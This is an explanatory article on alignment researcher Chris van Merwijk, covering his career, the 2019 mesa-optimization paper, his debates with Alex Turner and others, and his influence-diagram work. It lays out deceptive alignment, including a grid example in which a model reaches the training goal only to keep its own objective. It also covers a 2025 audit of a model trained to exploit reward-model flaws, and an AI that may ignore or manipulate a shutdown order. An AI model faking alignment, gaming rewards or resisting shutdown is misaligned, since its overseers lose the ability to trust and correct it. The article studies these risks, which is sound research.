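# Chris van Merwijk: career, research and public views on AI alignment

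## Career and research affiliations

Chris van Merwijk is a Dutch researcher in theoretical AI alignment, the field that studies how to make an AI system pursue what its designers intend. He is known mostly for a joint paper, *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019). It examines what happens when a trained model is itself an optimizer, meaning that it searches through options for one that scores well. The paper introduced the term "mesa-optimization" for this, and "inner alignment" for the problem of making the model's search criterion match the criterion used to select the model in training. Both terms are now common among alignment researchers. Van Merwijk worked at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and later at Carnegie Mellon University, and he has since published on the theory of decision problems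 and on the risk that AI causes human extinction.

All of this work uses the word "objective," which means a rule that scores outcomes. A route planner follows an objective when it compares the roads between two towns and picks the quickest. But engineers also use objectives to produce systems, by scoring what a system does and adjusting it until the score improves. The 2019 paper is about whether a system produced this way ends up following the objective used to produce it.

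A model is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on its parameters, a large set of numbers; a big neural network has billions of them. To adjust the parameters, engineers choose a loss function, a formula that returns a high number for bad outputs and a low number for good ones. Roughly, a procedure called gradient descent then runs the model on a few examples, calculates which direction of change in each parameter would lower the loss, and moves all the parameters a small step in those directions. Each step replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where θ is the parameters, L(θ) is the loss on the current examples, ∇L(θ) is the slope of the loss in each parameter, and η sets the size of the step. Repeating this many times selects, from all the possible parameter settings, one that scored well. Nobody writes the procedure that the finished model carries out, although the engineers write the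 loss function used to select it.

In a July 2020 podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Evan Hubinger on Inner Alignment, Outer Alignment*, the 2019 paper's first author warned against a common assumption that a model is trying to do well by the loss function because its parameters did well by it. Training shows only that the model behaved well on the examples it met, not what it would do on unfamiliar ones or what, if anything, it is aiming at. Hubinger divides the alignment problem along this line. Outer alignment is the problem of making the objective that the programmers write down match what they intend. Inner alignment comes next and concerns a model that has acquired an objective of its own.

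Researchers differ on what alignment covers. Hubinger defines the whole problem as preventing catastrophe from advanced AI. Within it, he focuses on what Paul Christiano, with whom he worked at OpenAI, calls intent alignment, which means building systems that try to do what people want.

### How the 2019 collaboration began

The paper came from researchers connected to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the dangers of advanced AI. In 2018 MIRI kept much of its research private by default, and what it published belonged largely to its agent foundations programme, which studies how to describe good reasoning and decision-making in an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. One branch of the programme, subsystem alignment, concerns the risk that part of an agent works at cross-purposes with the whole. In its *2018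 in review* (2019), MIRI attributed its greater clarity on subsystem alignment largely to the forthcoming paper by Hubinger, van Merwijk, Vladimir Mikulik, Joar Skalse and Scott Garrabrant. Garrabrant, who led the agent foundations research, gave the year's progress in that branch, including his own work, a grade of 2, or "weak-to-modest" on MIRI's scale.

Hubinger has said that the project started when he attended MIRI's summer fellows programme during a programming internship at MIRI. People there were discussing what they then called "optimization daemons". They worried that a model trained on some objective might not really be trying to achieve it. Hubinger and some others at the programme studied the problem, which led to the paper. He did not name the others in the interview.

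The programme was almost certainly the two-and-a-half-week one that MIRI ran in summer 2018 with the Center for Applied Rationality, a Berkeley organisation that teaches reasoning skills. MIRI (2018) reported more than 170 applications for 30 places, up from 50 for 20 places the year before. It thought the programme had done better than the previous year's at starting collaborations among participants and between them and MIRI's staff. MIRI's research interns also spent part of that summer distilling early research on subsystem alignment.

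It is less clear whether van Merwijk attended the summer programme. On 10 July 2018 the organisers gave everyone there a day to write up ideas for the AI Alignment Forum, a website for technical work on AI safety. *AI Alignment Writing Day 2018* (Pace, 2019) collects the 28 resulting posts, and lists Hubinger, Mikulik, Skalse and Garrabrant among the writers, but not van Merwijk. This is weak evidence of absence, because the posts carry only 24 names, fewer than the programme had places, and several are pseudonyms. MIRI described Hubinger as its research intern and van Merwijk, Mikulik and Skalse as "external collaborators", which could describe either fellows from the programme or people who joined the project afterwards. By Hubinger's account the paper grew out of the programme, but no public source shows how van Merwijk came to work on it.

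The paper took about a year to reach the public. Garrabrant and his MIRI colleague Abram Demski cited an earlier version, with the working title "The Inner Alignment Problem", in "Embedded Agency", their overview of the agent foundations programme. At the end of May 2019 the group was releasing the paper in instalments on the AI Alignment Forum. The full version followed as a preprint on 5 June, and Hubinger and colleagues last revised it in December 2021. In its newsletter, MIRI called the paper "one of our new core resources on the alignment problem".

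According to a note on the paper's title page, the first four authors contributed equally and are listed alphabetically, so van Merwijk is second only because his name is sorted under M. Garrabrant, listed fifth, is not part of that arrangement. In a forum comment written after March 2024 and collected in *All of Chris van Merwijk's Comments + Replies*, van Merwijk calls himself "one of Evan's co-authors" and does not claim any particular part of the work.

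By the end of 2025, MIRI also had a team working on AI governance. In *Announcing: MIRI Technical Governance Team Research Fellowship*, Brewer and Barnett (2025) invited applications to the team's eight-week research fellowship.

### Oxford

When the paper came out, van Merwijk was a research scholar at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded FHI at Oxford in 2005 to study large questions about humanity's future, and it was part of the university's Faculty of Philosophy. FHI later listed AI alignment, AI governance, existential risk and longtermism among the ideas it had helped to start. It closed in April 2024. Sandberg (2024) called his history, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, the institute's epitaph, and warned that one member's account would be neither unbiased nor complete.

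The Research Scholars Programme paid early-career researchers a salary for two years and gave them wide latitude. FHI's *Research Scholars Programme* describes the programme's purpose as developing judgement about which actions matter most for the long-term future, a subject FHI called macrostrategy. Scholars could do this by writing papers, advising a government or setting up an institution. They could take on six-week projects under a supervisor, met a personal advisor every fortnight, and spent three to six months of their second year on one larger project.

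Some scholars found the programme's supervision too light. Its project manager, rosehadshar (2020), published anonymous answers from about eleven of the nineteen scholars to date in *What FHI's Research Scholars Programme is like*. One said the best thing about the place was its "near-total freedom". Another, who had come from mathematics, missed having a supervisor to point out the theorem to prove and found it hard to tell whether their work was any good. Admission was competitive, with nine people starting in the first year out of roughly 150 applicants.

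Van Merwijk almost certainly belonged to that first cohort. In *Next steps for departing research scholars*, FHI named him among the first ten scholars to graduate, who were leaving "this autumn". The announcement is undated but must be from 2020. According to comments under *What FHI's Research Scholars Programme is like*, a post from August of that year, the first cohort began in October 2018 and was due to end in the coming autumn. The same comments give the cohort only nine members, so one of the ten leavers may have arrived by another route. That person was probably not van Merwijk, because FHI lists the 2019 paper among the things scholars produced while on the programme, and the programme was only eight months old by June 2019.

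Eight of the ten leavers made their plans public. Most were going elsewhere, to a think tank in Washington, a master's degree in London or a new forecasting organisation. Van Merwijk stayed at FHI and became a researcher on its AI safety team. Two others also stayed, Cassidy Nelson in biotechnology research and Max Daniel as manager of the scholars programme.

Van Merwijk began working at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) when its relations with Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy were already getting worse. According to FHI, the faculty froze the institute's fundraising and hiring from 2020. There is no public record of how long he stayed on the safety team. His 2022 paper on influence diagrams, which are graphs of decision problems, still lists Oxford as his affiliation, so he was either at the university or had only recently left when the paper went to press.

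### Carnegie Mellon

By 2024 he was affiliated with the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab at Carnegie Mellon University. The lab works on game theory, the mathematics of situations in which each party's best choice depends on what the others do, and tries to extend it to advanced AI agents. Such agents may differ from human players in ways that matter to the theory. For example, an agent may interact with a copy of itself or be able to read another agent's source code. The lab is particularly interested in when such agents would cooperate.

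Van Merwijk's funding came from a grant to the lab from the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that supports this kind of research. However, the 2024 paper that records the affiliation and the grant is about extinction risk and has little to do with cooperation. The paper lists his affiliation without a job title or dates, so his rank at Carnegie Mellon and how long he held the post remain unclear.

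No public institutional biography or forum profile gives his education, his route into alignment research or any position he has held since 2024.

### Publications

A computer-science bibliography, in its entry *Chris van Merwijk*, has three papers by him between 2019 and 2025. It leaves out the 2024 paper, probably because he signed that one "Christian van Merwijk". All four are joint work:

- **2019:** *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a preprint, on trained models that are themselves optimizers.
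- **2022:** *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams*, in the proceedings of the 36th AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence, one of the field's main conferences. It gives a test, which one can read off the graph of a decision problem, for whether a decision-maker could gain anything by observing a given variable.
- **2024:** *Extinction Risks from AI*, on which formal models could be used to investigate the hypothesis that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, results in human extinction.
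- **2025:** *Incentives for responsiveness, instrumental control and impact*, in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*, on what a decision problem gives an agent reason to respond to or to influence.

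## The 2019 paper on learned optimization

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective that the system explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle very reliably, but it is not an optimizer because it runs no search. A person did the searching earlier, by going through possible designs to find one that would hold water.

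Many trained models may be products of optimization without being optimizers themselves. Gradient descent is an optimizer because it searches through parameter settings for one with a low loss, but an image classifier it produces generally just turns pixels into labels. The definition is hard to apply because a model could arrive at the same moves by searching through plans or by following many rules of thumb, so its behaviour does not show whether it is an optimizer. "Risks from Learned Optimization" conceded that nobody had a precise, general definition of "optimizer", and that researchers could not see into neural networks well enough to check a given one. It also assumed that a system that searches will pursue something coherent, but admitted in a footnote that search might be neither necessary nor sufficient for this.

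### Base and mesa-optimizers

If training produces a model that searches, there are two optimizers. The base optimizer is the training process, and the base objective is the criterion it uses to select a model. The mesa-optimizer is the model, and the mesa-objective is the criterion it uses in its search. "Risks from Learned Optimization" takes "mesa" from a Greek word that it gives as the opposite of "meta". The term "mesa-optimizer" refers to the whole network, not a smaller agent inside it, and describes the kind of algorithm the network runs.

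Programmers choose the base objective, but they have no direct way to choose the mesa-objective. If the model always finds the best policy by its own lights, Hubinger and colleagues write the relationship as

θ* = argmax_θ E[O_base(π_θ)], where π_θ = argmax_π E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

Here π_θ is the policy (the rule for picking actions) of a model with parameters θ, E is an average over situations, and O_base and O_mesa are the two objectives. In the right-hand formula, the model chooses the policy that scores best on its own objective. In the left-hand formula, training chooses the parameters whose policy scores best on the base objective. O_mesa does not appear on the left, so training can affect it only through the behaviour it leads to. Two models that behave identically in training therefore score equally well on the base objective, even if their own objectives differ.

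Inner alignment means closing the gap between these two objectives, whereas outer alignment concerns whether the base objective was the right one. "Risks from Learned Optimization" illustrates the inner gap with evolution, which selected organisms for passing on their genes but produced human brains that pursue other goals, so people sometimes decide not to have children. Van Merwijk and his co-authors did not expect the comparison to hold up under close scrutiny and called it only an "evocative analogy".

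### The maze with red doors

A maze example shows how the inner gap could stay hidden. An agent learns to navigate mazes by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical score called the reward. The agent gets 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. Every door in the training mazes happens to be red, so an agent that looks for doors and an agent that looks for red things earn the same reward. Then someone puts the agent in a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors.

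| What the agent reaches | Score for "reach a door" | Score for "reach something red" |
|---|---|---|
| Red door (training) | 1 | 1 |
| Blue door (new maze) | 1 | 0 |
| Red object, not a door (new maze) | 0 | 1 |

An agent that heads for the blue door is robustly aligned, which means that its mesa-objective agrees with the base objective in new situations as well as old ones. An agent that heads for the red object is pseudo-aligned, which means that the two objectives agreed on the training data but differ elsewhere. "Risks from Learned Optimization" treats this failure as more dangerous than ordinary incompetence because the agent still navigates the new maze well but ends up in the wrong place.

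More varied mazes would break the coincidental link with colour, but some proxies are harder to remove. A cleaning robot might search for ways to sweep up dust, which gets the floor clean in training, and later find that it can scatter the dust and sweep it up again. A robot might also do good work because of a mistake. If its objective is to reduce the amount of stuff in existence, and it wrongly predicts that cleaning destroys dirt, it will clean until its model of the world improves, so getting better at reasoning would make it less useful.

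More data does not always help either. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that can press a button to turn on a lamp ten seconds later and is rewarded when the lamp lights up. An agent that maximizes button presses and one that maximizes light would both press the button as often as they can. The timing of the reward shows that the programmers wanted light, but training doesn't favour either agent because it selects on behaviour and both behave the same way.

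### When training would favour search

This matters only if training produces models that search, which "Risks from Learned Optimization" predicts mostly for varied tasks. Simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, but chess has far too many positions for a set of fixed responses, and the best chess programs of the time included a search written by engineers.

They offer a small model of why variety matters. Suppose an environment contains N situations, each of which needs a completely different policy. Training has P bits of optimization power to spend, where one bit is enough to halve the set of candidates. Producing a model that can do x bits of searching for itself costs training f(x) of them. The remaining P − f(x) bits go into tuning ready-made responses and have to stretch over all N situations, but the model can spend its whole x on whichever situation it is in. Each situation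 therefore gets

(P − f(x))/N + x

bits, and training should favour the x that makes this largest. An extra bit of internal search is worth having as long as it costs training less than N bits. With one situation it must cost less than one bit; with a thousand situations it can cost nearly a thousand. The authors call this a toy model with questionable assumptions. One that does a lot of the work is that no response is useful in two situations, since a good rule of thumb that covered hundreds of them would make tuning go much further.

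Training methods also affect whether a model learns to search. Most are biased toward simple models to some degree, and a search procedure can be more compact than a long list of answers. Even for a single maze, a general maze-solver may take less space to describe than every turn of the route. Large models with memory have more room for search, and tasks that involve predicting people may encourage it, because people plan. But gradient descent changes a model in small steps, so if a partial search algorithm performs no better than none, training may never produce a complete one.

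A penalty on slow computation should make mesa-optimizers rarer, because search takes time. But any that do arise would be under pressure to pursue a convenient proxy instead of working out what serves the base objective. Engineers could also make mesa-optimizers less likely by restricting a system to narrow tasks, or by writing the search themselves and training only the objective. Large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of varied human writing, fit several of the conditions that "Risks from Learned Optimization" describes as favourable to search. This is only a reason to look for search in them, because the paper attaches no probabilities to any of these factors.

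### Deceptive alignment

The case that worried the authors most is a model that scores well on the base objective only as a means to some other end. They call this deceptive alignment, and give three conditions that must all hold:

- The model's objective extends across parameter updates, so that it covers what happens after training next changes the model.
- The model can represent the fact that training selects it by a particular objective, and has some idea of what that objective is.
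- The model expects the threat of modification to end at some point, because training will finish or because of something the model does.

Hubinger and colleagues work through an example on a three-by-three grid. The base objective is to reach corner A, and the mesa-objective is to reach corner B as many times as possible over five runs. Training can change the model after each of the first two runs, but not later. If the model goes to B on the first run, training replaces its objective, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A on the first two runs, it keeps its objective and can go to B on the remaining three. A model that knows these rules can therefore reach B more often by going to A during training.

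*Risks from Learned Optimization* gives reasons for and against expecting training to produce a deceptively aligned model. It argues that most objectives that fit the training data would be the wrong ones, and that once a model scored well for strategic reasons, its real objective would have little effect on its output, so training would have little to correct. But a deceptive model would use computation to look for chances to defect, while an honestly aligned model could use that computation on the task. The paper leaves it uncertain how much computation this would take, and on hard tasks the amount might be small.

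"Risks from Learned Optimization" concludes that its analysis is "still only speculative". According to the paper, no system of 2019 produced dangerous mesa-optimizers, and whether later systems would was unknown. If mesa-optimizers turned out to be very rare, inner alignment would not be a concern at all. If engineers found a way to prevent them, that might be better than trying to align them.

### The exchange with Alex Turner

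Three years later Alex Turner, who had written his doctorate on the theory of reinforcement learning, published an essay whose argument van Merwijk thought the 2019 paper had already made. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) disputed the assumption that a system trained on reward will end up seeking reward. He argued that reward strengthens whatever computations led up to it during training. If a person presses a reward button each time a robot puts rubbish in the bin, the computations that get stronger are about rubbish and bins. The robot may later work out that the button produces reward, but its training has given it no reason to seize the button. Alignment researchers call that kind of takeover wireheading.

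Turner also claimed that reward does not express how good an outcome is and so should not count as an objective. In September 2023 he added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust a system's choice of actions directly and do not have it plan with a model of its environment.

In the comments, van Merwijk wrote that the essay's basic conceptual point was "entirely contained" in the 2019 paper, and asked what he was missing. He added that he was still surprised to meet people who had read the paper and believed in certain wireheading scenarios, so perhaps it had not conveyed everything he had in mind. Turner answered that the improbability of wireheading was only half of his essay. The other half was about what kind of thing a reward function is, and the 2019 paper consistently called it an objective. Van Merwijk did not see why the word mattered. He argued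 that two people who agree that reward affects behaviour only by reinforcing existing computations, and that it does not encode the model's own goal, would expect the same things to happen in training even if only one of them called reward an objective. Turner compared calling reward an objective to calling a blue cake red.

After a long gap, van Merwijk made a better argument. He pointed out that the paper's account of deception makes sense only if its authors saw training as reinforcement. In that account, training strengthens a model with the wrong objective because the model understands how training works and behaves accordingly. Describing the base optimizer as "trying" to achieve something and being "deceived" is only a metaphor for this process. Whether reward is an objective then depended on the meaning of "objective", which is loosely defined. He did not claim that the paper had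 communicated the point well.

Turner accepted that the authors had "good implicit models" of the point, but said he would not have written the paper that way if he had fully absorbed it. He also described explaining the idea, hearing that it was obvious, and then watching some of the same people keep making the mistake. Van Merwijk took this as evidence for his own side, arguing that people often fail to get an idea from one explanation, work it out for themselves, and conclude that the earlier explanation never contained it. By Turner's own account, not everyone understood his essay either. Van Merwijk also rejected the word "implicit", saying the authors had understood the point explicitly all along. Turner later reread *Utility ≠ Reward*, an earlier post that distinguishes being optimized by a reward from optimizing for it. He was "pleasantly surprised", and gave more credit to at least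 some earlier thinkers. His change of view concerned that post, not the 2019 paper, and he said other things had moved him the opposite way.

Van Merwijk has the better case on the narrower question. The maze example already shows that an agent trained on reward need not seek reward. Turner's essay has a very similar example, where the goal is the only red object, so selecting for reward equally selects for reaching red things. But the 2019 paper does call expected reward the base objective, and it mostly discusses what selection would favour, with much less about which computations each update strengthens. His concession about communication also looks right. In a review of Turner's essay, one reader recalled being able to "parrot back" the paper's terms but not understanding them until they read the essay.

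Some of the disagreement under the essay went beyond terminology. Paul Christiano, whose idea of intent alignment Hubinger works with, argued that a system with a sophisticated understanding of the world would score better by choosing actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task, so gradient descent would tend to select reward-seekers after all.

### Counting functions and counting parameter settings

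Van Merwijk defended the paper again in a dispute about how likely deception is. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) criticised the argument that AI systems will probably become schemers, which hide their real goals to gain power. According to this argument, a schemer could have almost any goal and still behave well in training, while a model that is not scheming needs a fairly specific one, so there are more possible schemers and training will probably produce one.

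They replied that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks cannot learn. Turner (2024), in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, quotes their example of a network trained to add four-digit numbers. Almost all functions that get the training sums right give wrong answers to other sums. Counting functions would therefore lead one to expect the trained network to be useless on new problems, but such networks do well on them.

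A function here is a complete table of inputs and outputs, and a parameter setting is one way of making a network compute that table. Some functions have many more settings than others. For example, a tiny network might multiply its input by a and then by b, where each can be −1, 0 or 1. It can compute three functions: return the input, return its negative, or return zero. A function picked at random from these three would be the zero function one time in three, but a setting picked at random would produce it five times in nine, because five of the nine settings include a 0. Anyone arguing about what training will find therefore has to estimate what share of settings leads to scheming, and nobody knows how to do that for a large network.

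In an edit of 5 March 2024, Turner reported that Hubinger agreed one cannot count functions. Hubinger said that his own arguments had always counted parameter settings or used the Solomonoff prior, a rule that gives more weight to shorter programs. Turner did not believe that an argument about parameter settings was possible, since Hubinger admitted that the space was too poorly understood. He also thought the Solomonoff prior was irrelevant to neural networks. Van Merwijk replied to this edit in a comment under Turner's post. He wrote that, as a co-author of the 2019 paper, he could "confirm this", and that he did not recall ever thinking seriously about a counting argument over functions.

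The paper gives van Merwijk some support. It says that there are many more ways to be pseudo-aligned than robustly aligned, "one for each indistinguishable objective function", but this counts objectives, not tables of inputs and outputs. Elsewhere, Hubinger and colleagues argue that with so many wrong objectives available, some will be simpler to describe than the right one. This is close to the reasoning about short programs that Hubinger later said he had meant. Van Merwijk's recollection is therefore believable, but it does not answer Turner's main objection, because neither the paper nor the comment estimates how much of the space of settings leads to deception.

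### Experiments from 2025

"Risks from Learned Optimization" predicted that producing a mesa-optimizer with 2019 technology would require an artificial setup. Two experiments from 2025 each provide part of what the paper described.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Thomas Bush and colleagues studied a network that had learned to play Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares, without having planning built in. They trained simple classifiers to read the network's internal activity and found that it represented where it would move and where it would push the boxes, several moves ahead. When they altered these representations, the network's behaviour changed to match. The plans formed in a way that resembled a search working forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time. This is good evidence of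 internal search, although it reveals less about any explicit objective used to score the plans. The network was also planning to do what its training rewarded, so there was no sign of a gap between its own objective and the training objective.

Samuel Marks and colleagues started from the goal instead. For *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, they taught a language model about 52 supposed flaws in reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. They then trained it to exploit most of these flaws. It also exploited the rest, as if it had learned to seek high scores from reward models in general. Four teams examined the model without knowing any of this, and three worked out what it was doing. The fourth had no access to the model's weights or training data. The learned goal clearly differs from being helpful to the user, but the researchers had deliberately trained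 it in, and the teams were not looking for a search procedure that used it.

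## Influence diagrams and the value of information

Van Merwijk's two papers on decision problems examine what a known goal gives an agent reason to observe, respond to or change. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt, 2022) gives a proven test for whether an agent could gain anything by seeing a particular variable before it decides. Van Merwijk and Ryan Carey contributed equally to the paper, and their coauthor Tom Everitt was at DeepMind.

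An influence diagram is a graph with three kinds of node. Chance nodes stand for events the agent does not directly choose, decision nodes for its choices, and utility nodes for the scores it tries to maximize. An arrow into a chance or utility node means its value may depend on the node the arrow comes from, while an arrow into a decision node means the agent sees the value of that earlier node before choosing. Adding probabilities turns the graph into a full decision problem. A policy gives the agent a rule for each decision, and the best policy has the highest expected total utility.

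Researchers can often draw the arrows without knowing the probabilities. The designers of a recommendation system know that it chooses posts and is scored on clicks, but they may have little idea how strongly a given post changes a reader's opinions. Some conclusions follow from the arrows alone. If the graph is just X → D → U, where D is a decision and U a utility, then X can affect U only through the agent's choice. A choice that is best for one value of X is therefore best for every value, so the agent can ignore X.

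The value of information measures what the agent gains by seeing X at decision D:

VoI = max E[U] with the link X → D − max E[U] without it

Each maximum is over all the policies available to the agent. Suppose X is a fair coin and U is 1 if D matches it and 0 otherwise. An agent that sees the coin can always score 1, and one that doesn't can average only 0.5, so the value of information is 0.5. The same graph also fits a game in which U is 1 if the agent chooses heads, however the coin lands, and in that game seeing the coin has no value. So the graph alone can't show that observing X is valuable, only that it could be for some choice of probabilities and payoffs.

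### Removing useless links

The test removes arrows into decisions one at a time. An arrow from X to D can be removed if X gives no further information about any utility that D can affect, once the agent's choice at D and everything else it saw there are known. A standard rule called d-separation determines this from the graph alone by checking that every path between X and those utilities is blocked. A known variable blocks a path that passes through it, unless two arrows on the path meet head to head there. A variable where two arrows do meet head to head blocks the path unless that variable or something downstream of it is known.

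Removing one useless arrow from an influence diagram can make another useless. Suppose an agent makes two decisions, its payoff depends only on those two choices, and it remembers the first when making the second. It sees the result of a coin toss before the first decision and a report of that result before the second. The report doesn't help with the second decision, because the payoff depends only on the choices, so the arrow from the report to that decision can be removed. Before this removal, the coin seems relevant to the first decision, because it could affect the payoff through the report and the second decision. Afterwards, the coin can affect the payoff only through the first decision, so the arrow from the coin to that decision can be removed too. The order of removal doesn't change the final graph.

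The 2022 theorem covers soluble diagrams, in which the agent can always work out its best rule for a later decision without knowing what rules it followed earlier. An agent that remembers all its past choices and observations meets this condition, and so does one that forgets only what no longer matters. The condition fails in a simple signalling game where one decision-maker sees how a coin landed and sends a signal, and a second sees only the signal and has to say how the coin landed. Whether the second should repeat the signal or reverse it depends on the code the first used.

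In a soluble diagram, a chance variable X can have positive value for a decision D exactly when the arrow from X to D survives the repeated removal. Dennis Nilsson and Steffen Lauritzen proved in 2000 that this test is sound, meaning that if the procedure removes the arrow, X has no value in any decision problem with that graph. The test could still have kept some arrows that were worthless under all possible probabilities. Van Merwijk and colleagues ruled this out by proving the test complete. They showed that whenever an arrow survives, there are probabilities and payoffs that make the information valuable.

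In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues had already proved completeness for a single decision, and Sanghack Lee and Elias Bareinboim had proved it independently. A 1999 attempt to prove it for several decisions had a gap, because it assumed that seeing X must help if X and the utility are statistically related. But if a coin flip determines a bonus that the agent gets whatever it does, the flip is related to the agent's utility, and seeing it doesn't help the agent choose.

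### How the proof works

Proving completeness requires building a decision problem in which X matters. With one decision, this means finding a path by which D affects the utility and another that connects X to the utility, then choosing what each variable on those paths does. Sometimes X is useful only in combination with another variable. Suppose Q and X are independent fair coin flips, written as 0 or 1, and the agent also sees O, which is 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. The utility is 1 if the agent guesses Q correctly and 0 otherwise. With both X and O, the agent can work out Q and always score 1, but with O alone it can do no better than chance. The general construction chains together as many of these steps as the graph requires.

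This can fail when there is a later decision, D′. Suppose the agent sees the coin X at both decisions, but only the later decision directly affects the utility. If the utility is 1 when D′ matches X, the agent can do anything at D and still get 1 by matching the coin at D′. X then has no value for D, although the test does not remove the arrow from X to D.

The repair gives the agent a task at D′ that depends on its choice at D. A hidden string has two random bits, and the choice at D determines which of them the agent sees before D′. At D′ it must name a position in the string and state the bit there. It gets one point if the bit is right and another if the position matches X. An agent that sees X at D can reveal the bit at the matching position and score 2. An agent that doesn't see X at D will reveal the wrong bit half the time. It can then name the revealed position and lose the second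 point, or name the matching position and guess the bit, for an average of 1.5. Its best overall average is 1.75, so seeing X at D is worth 0.25 points.

With more decisions, the paths in the repair can run through further decisions, which need their own repairs. Van Merwijk and colleagues call each set of paths a system and arrange the systems in a "tree of systems". The root is the system for the link from X to D, and each branch handles a decision on the paths of the system above it. They then work backward from the last decision. The agent has to pass on the right information there, which forces it to do the same at the decision before, and so on until it has to copy X at D.

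The argument would fail if one node had to play two roles in the tree, or if the agent could get the information by a route outside the tree. So the proof first makes a copy of each node for every place it occupies in the tree, and removes unnecessary arrows. A map called an ID homomorphism sends each copy back to its original node while keeping the information available at each decision the same. A node in the original graph can replace all its copies by carrying a list of their values. So if X is valuable in the enlarged diagram, it is also valuable in some decision problem on the original one.

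### An AI that learns from orders

Van Merwijk and colleagues apply the test to a model of obedience by Smitha Milli and colleagues, in which a person orders an action at each step and the AI then chooses which action to take. The AI sees only the person's order before acting. The test removes none of the arrows from orders to actions, so seeing an order can have positive value. This formalizes Milli and colleagues' claim that the AI can learn about its reward from the person's orders. The result is the same for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a related model in which the person's actions also change the environment directly.

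The result is modest, because a person who gave orders at random would fit the same graph, and the AI would have no reason to listen to them. In his doctoral thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (2024), Carey also warns that an AI that learns a person's goals may ignore or manipulate an instruction to shut down if its initial beliefs about those goals are even slightly wrong.

The theorem does not cover remembered decisions, and the test is incomplete for them. In the earlier example of two choices, the arrow from the first choice to the second survives the test because the payoff depends on both. But the agent can fix the best pair of choices in advance, so it gains nothing by remembering the first.

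Insoluble diagrams are harder to analyse. In the signalling game, the second decision-maker can always name the coin if it sees the signal but averages only 0.5 without it, so the past decision is valuable for the information it carries. Carey, Lee and Evans (2024), in *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems*, studied a stronger test by Lee and Bareinboim that covers such cases. They proved that one of its conditions is necessary, meaning that the observation can matter in a wide class of graphs that fail it, but they could not prove this for the other conditions. One obstacle is that an agent can sometimes hide a bit of information in its intermediate choices and recover it later, so it does just as well without the direct link. Whether the stronger test is complete was still an open question in 2024.

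### Response, control and impact

Carey, Eric Langlois, van Merwijk, Shane Legg and Everitt published the journal paper *Incentives for responsiveness, instrumental control and impact* in 2025. It moves from what an agent would benefit from seeing to how its best behaviour depends on the world and affects it. Before van Merwijk joined the project, Carey, Langlois and colleagues had defined incentives to respond and to control in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (2020). The 2025 paper adds incentives for impact and covers problems with several decisions. Its definitions concern what would happen if someone changed a variable, so the arrows in the diagrams have to represent causes.

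An agent has a **response incentive** on a variable if changing that variable would sometimes change its decision under every optimal policy. The paper's example is a university that predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. In this imagined population, race affects which school a student attends, and the school affects their education and grades, but gender affects neither. The best predictor therefore responds to race through the school, even though race is not an input, and does not need to respond to gender. Removing the school from the inputs removes the incentive, but also removes information that helps with prediction. In other settings designers want a response incentive, since a safe system should respond to an instruction to shut down.

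An **instrumental control incentive** concerns influence that helps the agent reach its goal. Let W be a variable, and let W_d be the value it would take if the agent chose d instead of its actual choice. The incentive exists if, for every optimal policy, setting W to W_d while leaving everything else about the choice in place can change expected utility. This requires a path of arrows from the decision through W to the utility. A recommendation system rewarded for clicks may have such an incentive on its users' opinions, because people with stronger feelings may click more predictably. An earlier definition counted anything the agent would benefit from controlling. Carey and colleagues point out that, under that definition, a chess program always has an incentive to make its opponent resign at once, even if it has no way to do so.

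The designers could instead score the recommender by the clicks its posts would get from users whose opinions had not changed. Altering opinions would then earn it nothing, but opinions might still shift if the posts people already like to click on are also persuasive. The paper calls this an **impact incentive**, meaning that every optimal policy moves the variable away from where some baseline policy would leave it, whether or not that helps the agent. A penalty for moving opinions would limit the effect but also give the system an incentive to control them, because it would score better by holding them near the baseline. That might be welcome if other people were using the site to radicalize its users, but not if the users were simply developing new interests.

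When an agent makes several decisions, an incentive can depend on what it does in its other decisions. For example, an agent might have to open a lock with the code 99, entering one digit at a time. If it enters 9 first, it has an incentive to control the second digit, but if it enters 8 first, nothing it does next will help. The single-decision tests can still rule out incentives in such cases.

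### What the diagrams can say about real systems

In *Incentives from a causal perspective*, Everitt, Fox and colleagues recommend this kind of analysis partly because it does not require a full understanding of how a system works inside. That is an advantage with large neural networks. But the analysis does require knowing which variables affect which, and Carey suggests this may be one reason few researchers have used the concepts in experiments. For example, to stop a recommender from manipulating opinions, its designers need either the recommender's own causal model of the manipulation or data on how opinions change without manipulation. Most leading systems in 2024 did not use explicit causal models, and the data may be expensive. A theorem by Jonathan Richens and Everitt implies that an agent that performs well under a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned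 the environment's causal structure. Carey doubts that this helps much yet, because real systems do not cope with every change, and whatever they have learned may be spread across millions of weights.

The tests are also more informative when they rule out an incentive. In that case, no optimal policy needs to behave that way, provided the graph is right. Otherwise, the incentive may be strong, weak or absent, and nobody has established how often it is present. Its strength is difficult to measure because the definitions compare what happens with what would have happened to the same person under a different choice. No experiment can observe both, so researchers have to make further assumptions. The definitions also describe optimal behaviour for the utility in the diagram, so they do not cover a model that pursues a different mesa-objective.

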